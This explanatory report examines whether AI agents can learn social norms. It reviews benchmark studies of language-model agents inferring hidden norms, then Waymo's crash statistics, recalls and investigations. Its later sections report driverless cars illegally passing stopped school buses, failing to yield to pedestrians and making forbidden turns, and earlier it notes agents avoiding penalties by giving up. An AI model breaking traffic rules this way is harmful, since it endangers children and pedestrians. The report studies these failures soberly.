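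Li and colleagues then freeze the newcomer's final guess and send the newcomer on new errands, three in the same café and three in another place, such as a bank or a library. They design each errand so that the shortest route would break the norm. Joint success means reaching both goals without breaking the norm. The table gives the percentage of café errands that ended in joint success.

| | Where agents go | How they move | Queues | Sharing | All norms |
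|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| Best person for each of 25 norms | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 |

The errands were easy for these models, which reached 86% to 96% of their goals. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success more than doubled when Li and colleagues told it the norm, so its main difficulty was discovering the norm. What the models learned mostly carried over to new places, where Claude Opus 5 scored 51.3%. Four smaller models with downloadable weights scored at most 3.3% in the café.

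The human figure of 88.0% counts only the best result for each norm. Li and colleagues had fifty people each try two norms from a random set of 25, so about four people tried each norm. If every person had a 41% chance of succeeding, at least one of four would succeed about 88% of the time. The average participant may so have done worse than Claude Opus 5. Li and colleagues wanted only to check that people could solve the tasks, and the figure is enough to show that.

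Li and colleagues also trained conventional reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error without language, for a million steps on each norm. Without penalties, the simpler design reached every goal in the café but broke the norm on nearly every errand. With penalties, it reached 10.7% of its goals, and joint success rose only slightly, from 6.7% to 8.0%. On about a fifth of its errands, it avoided penalties by giving up and waiting.

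### Learning from one's own sanctions and from other people's

By step 40 of one learning period in NormGym, GPT-5.6 Sol had wrongly inferred that agents must not move within a distance of six of anyone from another social group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that would have broken this supposed norm, and none received a cross. NormGym marks every breach with a cross, so any one of these moves was enough to refute the inference. The model revised it only at step 96, when one of its own moves received a cross.

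The model's instructions explained that a cross means a breach, but not that every breach brings a cross. Lax enforcement could therefore reasonably explain a few unpunished moves, but it is a much less plausible explanation for 173.

This episode fits a general pattern in which the models' guesses improved most after their own breaches, less after other agents' breaches, and hardly at all after watching others comply. Most of the improvement came in the first 50 steps. After that, the models kept breaking norms and receiving crosses without learning much more. The human participants mostly reported learning by watching others, or from both kinds of evidence. Learning mainly from one's own breaches is tolerable in a simulated café but would not be on a hospital ward.

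The test's design may exaggerate the gap between a model's own sanctions and other agents'. The model's written memory recorded every sanction it had received in the last ten steps, plus up to five older ones. Other agents' sanctions appeared only as crosses in a picture, so the model lost them unless it mentioned them in its own notes. This difference explains less about the 173 moves, since about three of them happened at every step.

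Experiments with less peculiar norms better show how models learn from others. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) put six models into simulated group chats with hidden norms, such as responding to bad exam results with dark jokes instead of sympathy. The more examples of a norm Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had seen before first breaching it, the fewer breaches they tended to commit afterwards. The correlations were modest, at −0.33 and −0.24, and the four smaller models showed no such effect.

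The form of the sanction also affected how the six models responded in these chats. Overall, they backed down 80.4% of the time after a direct rebuke but only 61.4% of the time after mockery. These figures overstate learning because Jacniacki and Bilski counted an apology as backing down, and a model can apologise without identifying what it did wrong.

In *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026), from the same company, then removed sanctions. They showed models 38 group chats whose members followed an unstated norm, and asked the models to write the next message. Claude Fable 5 followed the norm in 47.4% of chats. When the instructions added that a local pattern or norm might be relevant, it followed the norm in 81.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 36.8% to 84.2%. Other models improved much less, and one got worse. A Gemini model judged the answers, which may have favoured Gemini but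 can't explain Claude's improvement.

Some strong models can evidently learn a norm from example alone if something prompts them to look for one. NormGym's instructions told every model to infer the norm, so lack of a prompt can't explain the results there. A likelier reason is that the chat norms were ones real groups might have. A few dark jokes may be enough for a model to recognize a familiar kind of group, but NormGym's rule against moving on odd-numbered turns in a café doesn't fit any familiar kind of café.

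### Training a small model to learn norms

Li and colleagues tried to improve normative competence by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a particular task. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model, on 33 of the norms and tested it on 17 others of the same four kinds. The most successful version was trained both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether another agent's move broke the norm. Its joint success rose from 0% to 13.7%, or 7 of 51 errands.

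A version of the model that practised only judging other agents' moves improved from 53.4% to 79.9% accuracy on norms it had never seen, where random guessing would give 50%, but its joint success on full errands stayed at zero. Even after training, no version revised its guesses much in response to what other agents did.

A model this small doesn't represent Claude Opus 5 well, so training a larger model could still give better results. The results do suggest that developers should test a trained agent on whole tasks, because an agent that scores well at recognising breaches of norms may not do well on those tasks.

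Designers can also build a system to pay attention to other agents' sanctions. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave agents a component that learned from every public sanction which behaviour the group approved of, and a motive to punish as the group did. Norms emerged among these agents, but their simulated worlds were simple, and nobody has yet shown that a similar component would help a language model in a real workplace.

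### A debate that shuts out newcomers

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) moves the problem from a grid to a conversation. Three agents debate difficult multiple-choice questions. Two of them, running on GPT-5 Nano, follow a hidden norm about how to write. The third, a newcomer, runs on Gemma 3 4B, a small model that gets more answers right when it can read the others' reasoning. If the newcomer's message follows the norm, the other two share their reasoning. Otherwise, each replies only "No response."

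Wynn and colleagues used 48 norms. Some require a symbol, a greeting or exactly three paragraphs. Others use invented words, so that a message must begin with "gramblix" or replace every "and" with "drendal". Over 50 questions, the newcomer gradually moves from watching the debates to joining them.

A newcomer with only a record of its last ten debates mostly failed to follow the norm, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Replacing the small model with a version of Claude Sonnet didn't solve the problem. Wynn and colleagues conclude that a newcomer needs a separate "normative module" to infer norms. This module edits each message before the newcomer sends it.

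They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit rewrites the message to match past conversations, without stating a rule.
- Infer + Edit first writes down the norm it thinks the others are following, then applies it.
- The contrastive module compares messages that followed the norm with ones that met refusal.
- The theory-of-mind module estimates what each of the other agents believes the norm to be.

Direct Edit did best, following the norm 61.4% of the time on average. Infer + Edit's results depended heavily on the model that ran it, reaching 63.3% with Gemma 4 31B but only 5.9% with Qwen3 8B. Across designs and models, agents followed norms that needed one small insertion 60.8% of the time, but norms that set an exact count only 17.2%. An agent may know that it must use a word exactly twice and still miscount, so breaking a count norm doesn't always mean the agent failed to learn it.

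The claim that memory alone is insufficient needs a qualification, because part of the modules' advantage may come from a hint in their instructions. Three of the modules had instructions to look for a norm, and the fourth had instructions to match the others' way of writing. The instructions to the newcomer without a module suggested finding ways to restart the conversation if others wouldn't engage, but didn't mention a norm. Winiarek and colleagues found a jump after adding a similar hint, which makes this explanation more plausible, at least for strong models.

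Some of the modules' instructions also conflicted with the norms. Wynn and colleagues told the theory-of-mind module to ignore differences in length, although several norms set a length. They told the contrastive module to write plain text without special characters, although many norms required a symbol or an emoji. Both modules might have scored higher with better instructions.

### Copying habits along with norms

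In a second experiment, Wynn and colleagues gave individual agents habits that the community didn't enforce. For example, one agent might write everything in lower case, while the norm required only a smiley. A newcomer that also copies the lower case is over-imitating, which means copying behaviour that neither the task nor the norm requires.

The agents that followed the norm best also tended to copy the most habits. In one case the norm was to include a lightning symbol. The theory-of-mind module identified this norm, but also treated a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required in every message. The two modules designed to attend to sanctions also copied habits, though somewhat less than the others.

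Wynn and colleagues then limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, so that copying them left less room for anything else. An agent that understood which behaviour the group enforced would drop the sonnet, but with the modules running on Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues infer from this that the agents went on copying. That is probably right, although some of the long-winded habits, such as numbered reasoning steps, are common in language models anyway.

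Wynn and colleagues contrast this with research on children, who copy selectively and copy less when it has a downside for them. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a typical experiment in which an adult performs a pointless action and then a useful one to get a reward. Most children copy both. If a puppet then skips the pointless action, children often tell it off, which suggests that they took the action for a norm. However, *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports high rates of copying among adults as well as children who didn't know they were in an experiment, which is consistent with people copying nearly everything.

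NormGym seems to provide contrary evidence on imitation. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit, such as pausing after every move. The model's joint success stayed at 100% on six norms but fell on the other two, each of which banned one door. In one of these, the model took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and giving way, and missed the ban on the door.

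The two studies measured different things, which may account for much of the disagreement. Wynn and colleagues counted every copied habit. In NormGym, an agent that paused after each move could still score 100% if it reached its goals without a breach. The models' written guesses suggest that they picked up a lot besides the norm. In Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43% of the separate rules were ones the community didn't have. For example, it correctly described a bent queue but added areas that nobody should enter. Such unnecessary caution does little harm in a café with several routes to the door.

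The form of the sanction probably matters too. A red cross in NormGym follows a single move, so it has few possible causes, whereas "No response." follows a whole message, in which any word, symbol or paragraph break could be at fault. The safest reply to such a vague sanction is to copy everything, particularly in writing, where adding an extra star takes almost no effort. Direct Edit also had instructions to make messages consistent with the patterns in earlier conversations, so it was following those instructions when it copied a habit.

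The experiments also differ in model size, and GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than any model in the main debate experiments. But Gemma 4 31B, the largest model that ran the modules in those experiments and the best at following norms, still over-imitated. Testing GPT-5.6 Sol in the debate and counting copied habits in NormGym would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models.

### Norms that change and sanctions that are hard to see

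The norm in each NormGym community never changes, so the scores are weak evidence for or against the claim that machines cannot learn open environments. A care home's norms change when a resident dies or a new manager arrives. An agent then has to notice that an old rule has lapsed, often from the fact that nobody objects any more. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to draw that kind of conclusion from the 173 unpunished moves. Real communities also enforce many norms at once, and members disagree about some of them.

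Sanctions in NormGym are immediate, public and always correct. On a hospital ward, complaints may come late, and a breach may go unpunished only because nobody saw it or because a senior doctor committed it. Such evidence is harder to learn from than NormGym's red crosses, so an agent that does badly in NormGym is unlikely to do well on a ward using the same learning method.

The ward is easier in one respect, though, because a newcomer there can ask what the norm is, and colleagues often explain a norm when they correct somebody. Neither test allowed the newcomer to ask. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90.7% once it had been told the norm, so a robot that asked good questions might avoid much of the difficulty, as long as people knew the answer and had time to give it.

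The newcomers also never had to punish anyone for breaking a norm. Communities differ in how they punish violations, and people learn those differences by watching, according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*. A care robot would need some of this knowledge to decide whether to speak up when a visitor wakes a sleeping resident or leave it to the staff.

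The scores may already be out of date. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are newer than the models Li and colleagues tested, and no NormGym results for either appear to have come out by early December 2026.

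## Crash records and observation of driverless cars in traffic

Driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles among people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. The newcomers in NormGym, by contrast, had 200 steps to learn one invented norm, and their failures hurt nobody. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other American cities. Waymo's crash record is the strongest evidence that a machine can safely take over an open-ended activity governed by norms.

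### Sixty-four crashes in fifty million miles

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same four urban areas. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people typically report to the police (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). In the full paper, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million, over 222 billion miles. The 95% confidence interval puts Waymo's rate at 25% to 40% of the human rate, so luck is very unlikely to explain the difference.

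| | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Two crashes in Austin are too few to support a firm conclusion. The overall comparison also weights the cities differently, because Los Angeles accounts for about 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. Correcting for this changes the result little. At each city's human crash rate, Waymo's mileage would have produced about 192 crashes, so the actual 64 is still a 67% reduction.

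Waymo's cars seldom seem to have caused the crashes they were in. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. In two-vehicle crashes, a Waymo rear-ended the other vehicle twice and was rear-ended 13 times.

Waymo's crash rate stayed well below the human rate as its cars moved into new cities, although Landgrebe and Smith warn that a trained system's performance isn't guaranteed once conditions change. The record suggests that a partial model of traffic can be good enough to avoid most crashes. It doesn't refute Landgrebe and Smith's thesis, which is about matching human intelligence in general. Waymo also chooses where its cars drive, and the cars can call on remote assistance.

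### Under-reporting, road types and the average driver

Throughout those years, companies had to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. People report far less, and the police never learn of about half of all crashes in the United States and a third of those with injuries. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company's fame.

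The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgements about which crashes to count. They began with 372 crashes of driverless Waymos on public roads. Counting all of them would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. They excluded 308 as too minor, were sure that 25 should count, and included another 39 as "maybe". Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if they had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308, which is hard to believe.

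Some of the companies' reports mention police involvement, which also allows a rough check. Across all companies, the reports mentioned it for 68% of the crashes that the researchers considered reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. If the same percentages applied to Waymo's driverless cars, the police would have been involved in about 83 of the crashes, which is more than 64 but still 59% below the human rate.

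Waymo's cars and the human drivers may also have driven on a different mix of roads. The study left out motorways for both groups, because driverless Waymos didn't use them at the time. But 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, so Waymo's cars may have spent more time on slow streets. Similarly, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human drivers' crashes, so its cars may have driven more at night, when human drivers crash more often. Nobody has the mileage figures needed to check either possibility.

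Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, partly because they often had no occupants to injure. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. Fatal crashes are too rare for a comparison. At the human rate, there would be about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of the same result.

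The human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) criticizes this standard as too low, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average doesn't make a fleet "safe". The average is still the right comparison for predicting what would happen if Waymos replaced a random sample of today's drivers, but not for deciding how well a car ought to drive. Waymo uses a model of an attentive driver in some of its other research.

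The finding also applies to only one company. Cruise, then General Motors' driverless taxi business, had 41 driverless crashes that people would probably have reported, but it didn't publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

### Waymo's figures to June 2026

Waymo's own safety page covers more than five times as many miles, with 271.3 million driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. It also calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off. Seven crashes injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected at the human rate.

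Empty seats can't explain why so few Waymo airbags deployed, because the airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, though it publishes the data so that others can check them. It also makes two adjustments that IIHS does not. It raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its human rate for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.27 for IIHS, which also included Oakland and other surrounding areas. Allowing for unreported crashes would raise the IIHS rate only to about 1.9, so most of the difference presumably comes from location. Waymo's cars have a rate of 0.67 in the city, which is 90% below Waymo's human figure and 47% below IIHS's. Their rate is lower in both comparisons, but the size of the benefit is much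 less certain.

Waymo's comparison of its crash rate with that of human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits a cyclist, the Waymo isn't counted as involved. This is statistically fair, because police records don't count untouched human-driven cars either. But it means the comparison can omit even a crash if the driverless car contributed by confusing somebody.

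### Breaches and blockages without a crash

Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post journalist, had trouble getting Waymos to stop for him at a marked crossing near his home in San Francisco. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how he stepped out, looked at the approaching car and waited to see what it would do. In one week he filmed Waymos failing to give way more than a dozen times, sometimes while he was stuck on the island in the middle of the road. None of the cars hit him, so crash records would not include these failures.

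A dozen failures to yield don't show how often Waymo's cars fail without a count of the cars that did stop. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* also observes that many human drivers seem to have driven straight through the same crossing. Waymo did not admit breaking the law, but it acknowledged that its cars could interact better with pedestrians, as quoted in Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks*.

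Fowler's videos are compatible with Waymo's low rate of injuries to pedestrians. A car may correctly predict every time that it will be past the crossing before the pedestrian reaches its lane, and so hurt nobody, but the pedestrian still has to wait despite having priority. The norm of yielding helps pedestrians cross busy roads as well as protecting them from being hit, and only the protection affects the crash rate. Waymo's cars have also illegally passed stopped school buses, which could likewise leave the crash rate unchanged as long as no child was in the way.

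Driverless cars can also cause trouble by blocking traffic, which crash rates don't count, even if a car holds up an ambulance for ten minutes. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) quotes a witness's account of six Cruise cars that stood at a San Francisco junction for 20 minutes, two on the wrong side of the road, while traffic came to a standstill. In December 2025, InsideEVs covered a video of three Waymos blocking one another on a street in the same city.

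### Working out who goes first

Researchers who study traffic through video look closely at a few seconds of movement. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes a study in which Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos. The videos showed Waymo's cars and Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a system that a human driver must supervise.

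In one video, a family of four stands at the kerb of an American residential street with no marked crossing. A self-driving car approaches and slows down, and both adults wave it on. It stops beside them anyway and stays there for 11 seconds. The family reasonably assumes the car is giving way and starts to cross, but it then moves off and they jump back onto the pavement. Someone in the back seat winds down the window and shouts an apology for what the car did.

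Each of the car's movements makes sense on its own. It slowed for people near the road and set off once the way had been clear for a while. But it failed to recognise the situation. The wave had already settled who should go first, and when the car didn't respond to it and stayed stopped, the family took the long stop as a new offer and accepted it. The car's software apparently treated stopping as a way to avoid a collision and didn't account for people reading it as a message.

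In a later article in The Conversation, *Driverless cars stopping dead seems to be a default setting*, Brown writes that the cars' most common response to anything unusual is to stop, even for a slightly misplaced traffic cone. One cause is that the software sorts the world into broad categories. It classes both someone marching in a demonstration and someone running for a bus as pedestrians, although a human driver would expect them to do different things. Brown and his colleagues suggest designing the cars to make and accept offers through gaps, speed, position, indicators and stops, as human drivers do.

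These videos can't show how often such failures happen, because enthusiasts chose what to upload and the researchers looked for them. Some of the footage is also probably more than five years old, since Brown (2021) was already lecturing on the subject that September in *The halting problem*.

Later filming still showed similar trouble. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) reports Brown's observations of driverless cars in the United States. At junctions where all four roads have a stop sign, drivers go in order of arrival and settle close cases by creeping forward or holding back. The driverless cars were slow to decide, and sometimes set off at the same time as another car and then stopped again, leaving people unsure what the cars were doing. Brown's colleague Hannah Pelikan, who rode and filmed self-driving shuttle buses over a long period, saw their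 sudden halts confuse other road users. She argues that a bus should detect when people make room for it and quickly take the opportunity.

### Caution that others exploit

People change their behaviour around cautious cars. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews field studies in which human drivers followed automated vehicles more closely than they followed other human drivers, and could take advantage of them by cutting in abruptly. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) reports an experiment in which 27 people each crossed 20 times in front of a real automated vehicle while a human operator stood ready to stop it. The operator made three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without that protection. A car that everyone knows will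 always stop encourages the same behaviour, and may then struggle to get through a busy junction.

Waymo has made its cars more forceful. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director at the company, saying that it wanted them to be "confidently assertive" because passive cars disrupt traffic. Ludwick gave the example of Waymos now crossing a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, as human drivers do. Before the change, one regular passenger spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it.

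So a fault that looked like a lack of common sense had largely disappeared a few years later. But Bindley also describes new complaints. Police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo make a U-turn beside a sign forbidding it. Another Waymo left a four-way stop at the same time as the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, and a third accelerated as soon as a pedestrian was no longer in front of it. Someone had also heard of a Waymo rolling through a stop sign, though the company says its cars are designed to stop completely. These are anecdotes, and the company wouldn't discuss particular incidents. But they are what one would expect if developers gave more weight to making progress and the change also affected situations where they hadn't intended it to apply.

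Passengers responsible for others may also want to be in command of the car, which neither lower crash rates nor smoother driving can provide. For *Autonomous Individuals in Autonomous Vehicles*, Stayton, Cefkin and Zhang (2017) put 14 people in a simulator at a Nissan research centre. The simulated car stopped at roadworks and at an accident, and had to cross a double yellow line to get past. Participants could take the wheel or wait for a remote supervisor to send the car a new path. In interviews afterwards, several said they would trust the system with their own safety sooner than with that of friends or family, and one said he would turn it off if his partner were in the car. Stayton and colleagues conclude that being responsible for others means being in command and answerable, as well as being statistically safe. The participants came from inside the company and had never ridden in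 a Waymo, so their attitudes may differ from those of today's passengers.

### Safer on average, unreliable on one rule

A low crash rate can hide a serious weakness because any one rule applies to only a small part of driving. Suppose a car meets a police officer directing traffic once every 1,000 miles and misreads the signal one time in ten. It would misread 100 signals in a million miles. If one misreading in a thousand leads to a crash, that adds 0.1 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate would rise from 1.28 crashes per million miles to 1.38, still 66% below the human rate. If human drivers misread the signal one time in a hundred, they would be ten times as reliable on this rule, but nobody could tell that from the crash totals.

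To find such a weakness, testers have to count encounters with the rule itself. Suppose the car breaks the rule with probability p each time, and the encounters are independent. The chance of n encounters without a breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest breach rate still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the solution is p ≈ 3/n for large n. After 3,000 clean encounters, testers can say only that the breach rate is probably below one in 1,000. A fleet with that record could still commit almost 20 breaches a day if it met the situation 20,000 times a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million clean encounters.

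Treating encounters as independent tends to overstate the evidence. If the cars passed the same crossing 3,000 times without error on dry afternoons, that is weak evidence of how they would behave on a wet evening, when the same fault could appear in every car at once. Human drivers vary, so one person's misunderstanding of a rule doesn't spread to the whole city. Because the cars share software, a company can correct a fault in all of them with a single update. But if the update changes how the cars handle a situation, their earlier error-free encounters with it are no longer good evidence, and the testers have to start again.

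## What investigations of particular failures found

In August 2025 Waymo changed how its cars predict what other road users will do, and some then began driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. None of them hit anyone, so the problem didn't show up in crash statistics. Bus cameras, local television and Waymo's own monitoring revealed it. Two federal agencies investigated: the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which looks for the causes of accidents and recommends changes but can't order them.

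Waymo had similar trouble in 2026 with police hand signals and closed motorway lanes. Much of what outsiders know about the causes comes from recall reports, which a company must file with NHTSA when it decides that its vehicles have a safety defect. Waymo owns all its cars, so it usually carries out a recall by sending them new software.

### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

Texas law requires a driver who approaches a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing to stop and stay stopped, whether or not the driver can see a child. Most American drivers learn this rule early.

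NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025 after a television station showed footage from Atlanta. In its questions to Waymo, NHTSA described a car that came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus. The car passed close to students getting off, turned left across the front of the bus, and drove past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened, partly because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

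Waymo gave its explanation that December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The cars have features that stop them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. Waymo had installed the features earlier but did not see this behaviour until the August release changed the cars' predictions.

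The software wrongly predicted that a bus with its stop arm out was trying to move, and it ranked getting out of the way above staying stopped. Waymo's repair reversed that ranking, which was sensible because staying stopped protects children even when the prediction is wrong. But the repair works only if the software recognises that the bus's signals are on.

Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. Engineers found the cause in October while looking into a rise in such events. A safety committee approved the repair on 30 October, outside the normal release schedule, and every affected car had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case.

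The explanation doesn't seem to cover every case, though. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counts six incidents since May, three months before the release that Waymo blamed. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs school transport in Austin, said the cars treated a bus like a stop sign and that some hadn't stopped at all. A fault that made stopped or stopping cars set off again doesn't easily explain cars that never stopped.

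By 20 November, Austin's school district had documented 19 violations in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses. In one, a student was still in the road when the car drove past, according to a letter from the district's lawyer quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The district complained that five of the 19 happened after Waymo announced its repair on 5 November. Some cars didn't receive the repair until 17 November, so those five are weaker evidence that it failed than they seem.

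The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school, and Waymo refused. In early December the district lent the company seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test. The district recorded more violations that month and in January, by which time every car had the new software, and its total reached 24. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026) reports that children were visible in seven of the first 22 recordings.

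### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

The ranking fault can't explain the best-documented of these later cases. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, a road with no central divider, and extended its stop arms. An empty Waymo was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

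Three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus then drove past it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane beside the Waymo. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

The software had handled the situation correctly until a person gave it false information. NTSB hasn't yet determined a probable cause or explained the assistant's mistake in its preliminary account. The assistant may have had a poor picture or been careless. Either way, Waymo had designed a process in which one person's answer could send a stopped car past a bus. The process doesn't seem to have required more certainty for a "No" than for a "Yes", even though a mistaken "No" put children at risk and a mistaken "Yes" would only have made an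 empty car wait briefly.

Five human drivers also passed that bus, so a machine that learned the norm from the traffic on East Oltorf Street that morning would have learned that stopping was optional.

### Whether the school-bus repair worked

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether Waymo's repair was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the repair. Opening a query doesn't mean NHTSA has found that the repair failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

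"Most" is hard to interpret without that total. Austin and Atlanta had together recorded 25 incidents by 20 November 2025. If NHTSA included them all, roughly 25 or more must have followed, far more than the two districts have made public. If it included only a few, the number that followed could be small.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This fits NHTSA's findings if most of the later incidents happened over the winter. The lack of citations is also evidence that the cars improved. Published accounts date at least six violations in Austin to roughly the four months after the repair. The last was on 25 March, when a car passed a bus that was loading children, and NTSB is investigating it (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, 2026). Schools were then open for about five months before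 Waymo's statement. At the earlier rate, we would expect about seven violations in that time, and the chance of none would be below one in a thousand.

The cars in Austin therefore probably improved, unless the authorities changed how they issue citations. Waymo hasn't publicly described what it changed after the first repair. Citations also miss any violation that no camera records. All 519 of Austin's school buses have cameras, but other districts may have fewer. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented violations around its buses, which could mean the cars drove better there or fewer people were checking.

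Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) reports that Austin's school police had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds when Waymo's total stood at 24. If both figures cover the same months, Waymo's cars committed about one violation in 300. They did worse than the average driver if they accounted for less than one in 300 of the city's encounters with stopped buses, and better if they accounted for more. If the 7,000 instead covers a full school year, as Hafezizadeh's account suggests, the threshold is closer to one in 150. Nobody has published Waymo's share of the encounters, so these figures don't yet show whether its cars did better or worse than the average driver. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)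 reports that Waymo believes the November update made its cars better than human drivers at this, but the company hasn't released the rates behind that claim.

Travis Pickford, the school police's assistant chief, said that about 98% of people who received one violation in the autumn term did not receive a second, whereas Waymo kept getting them. Chance alone could produce the 98% figure, so it is not proof that people learn from a fine. If 7,000 violations fell at random on half a million vehicles, about 99% of the vehicles caught once would not be caught again, even if no driver learned anything. Waymo's whole fleet, however, counts as one offender and meets far more buses than any single driver. Pickford's contrast still supports a narrower point. All of Waymo's cars run the same software, so a warning about one car applies to the whole fleet, and the company had received many warnings.

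### An officer's order after the officer disappears

AutoSpies (2026) summarises Waymo's filing for recall 26E087000, which describes a collision on 8 May 2026 at a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing vehicles then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

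A traffic officer's signal to stop remains in force until the officer gives another signal or stops directing traffic. Few drivers have heard this rule stated, because anyone who understands the gesture as an order already knows it. A red light is easier for a machine because it stays lit, and the software can recheck it every fraction of a second. Software can't recheck an officer's gesture once it ends, so it has to store the order, who gave it and what would end it.

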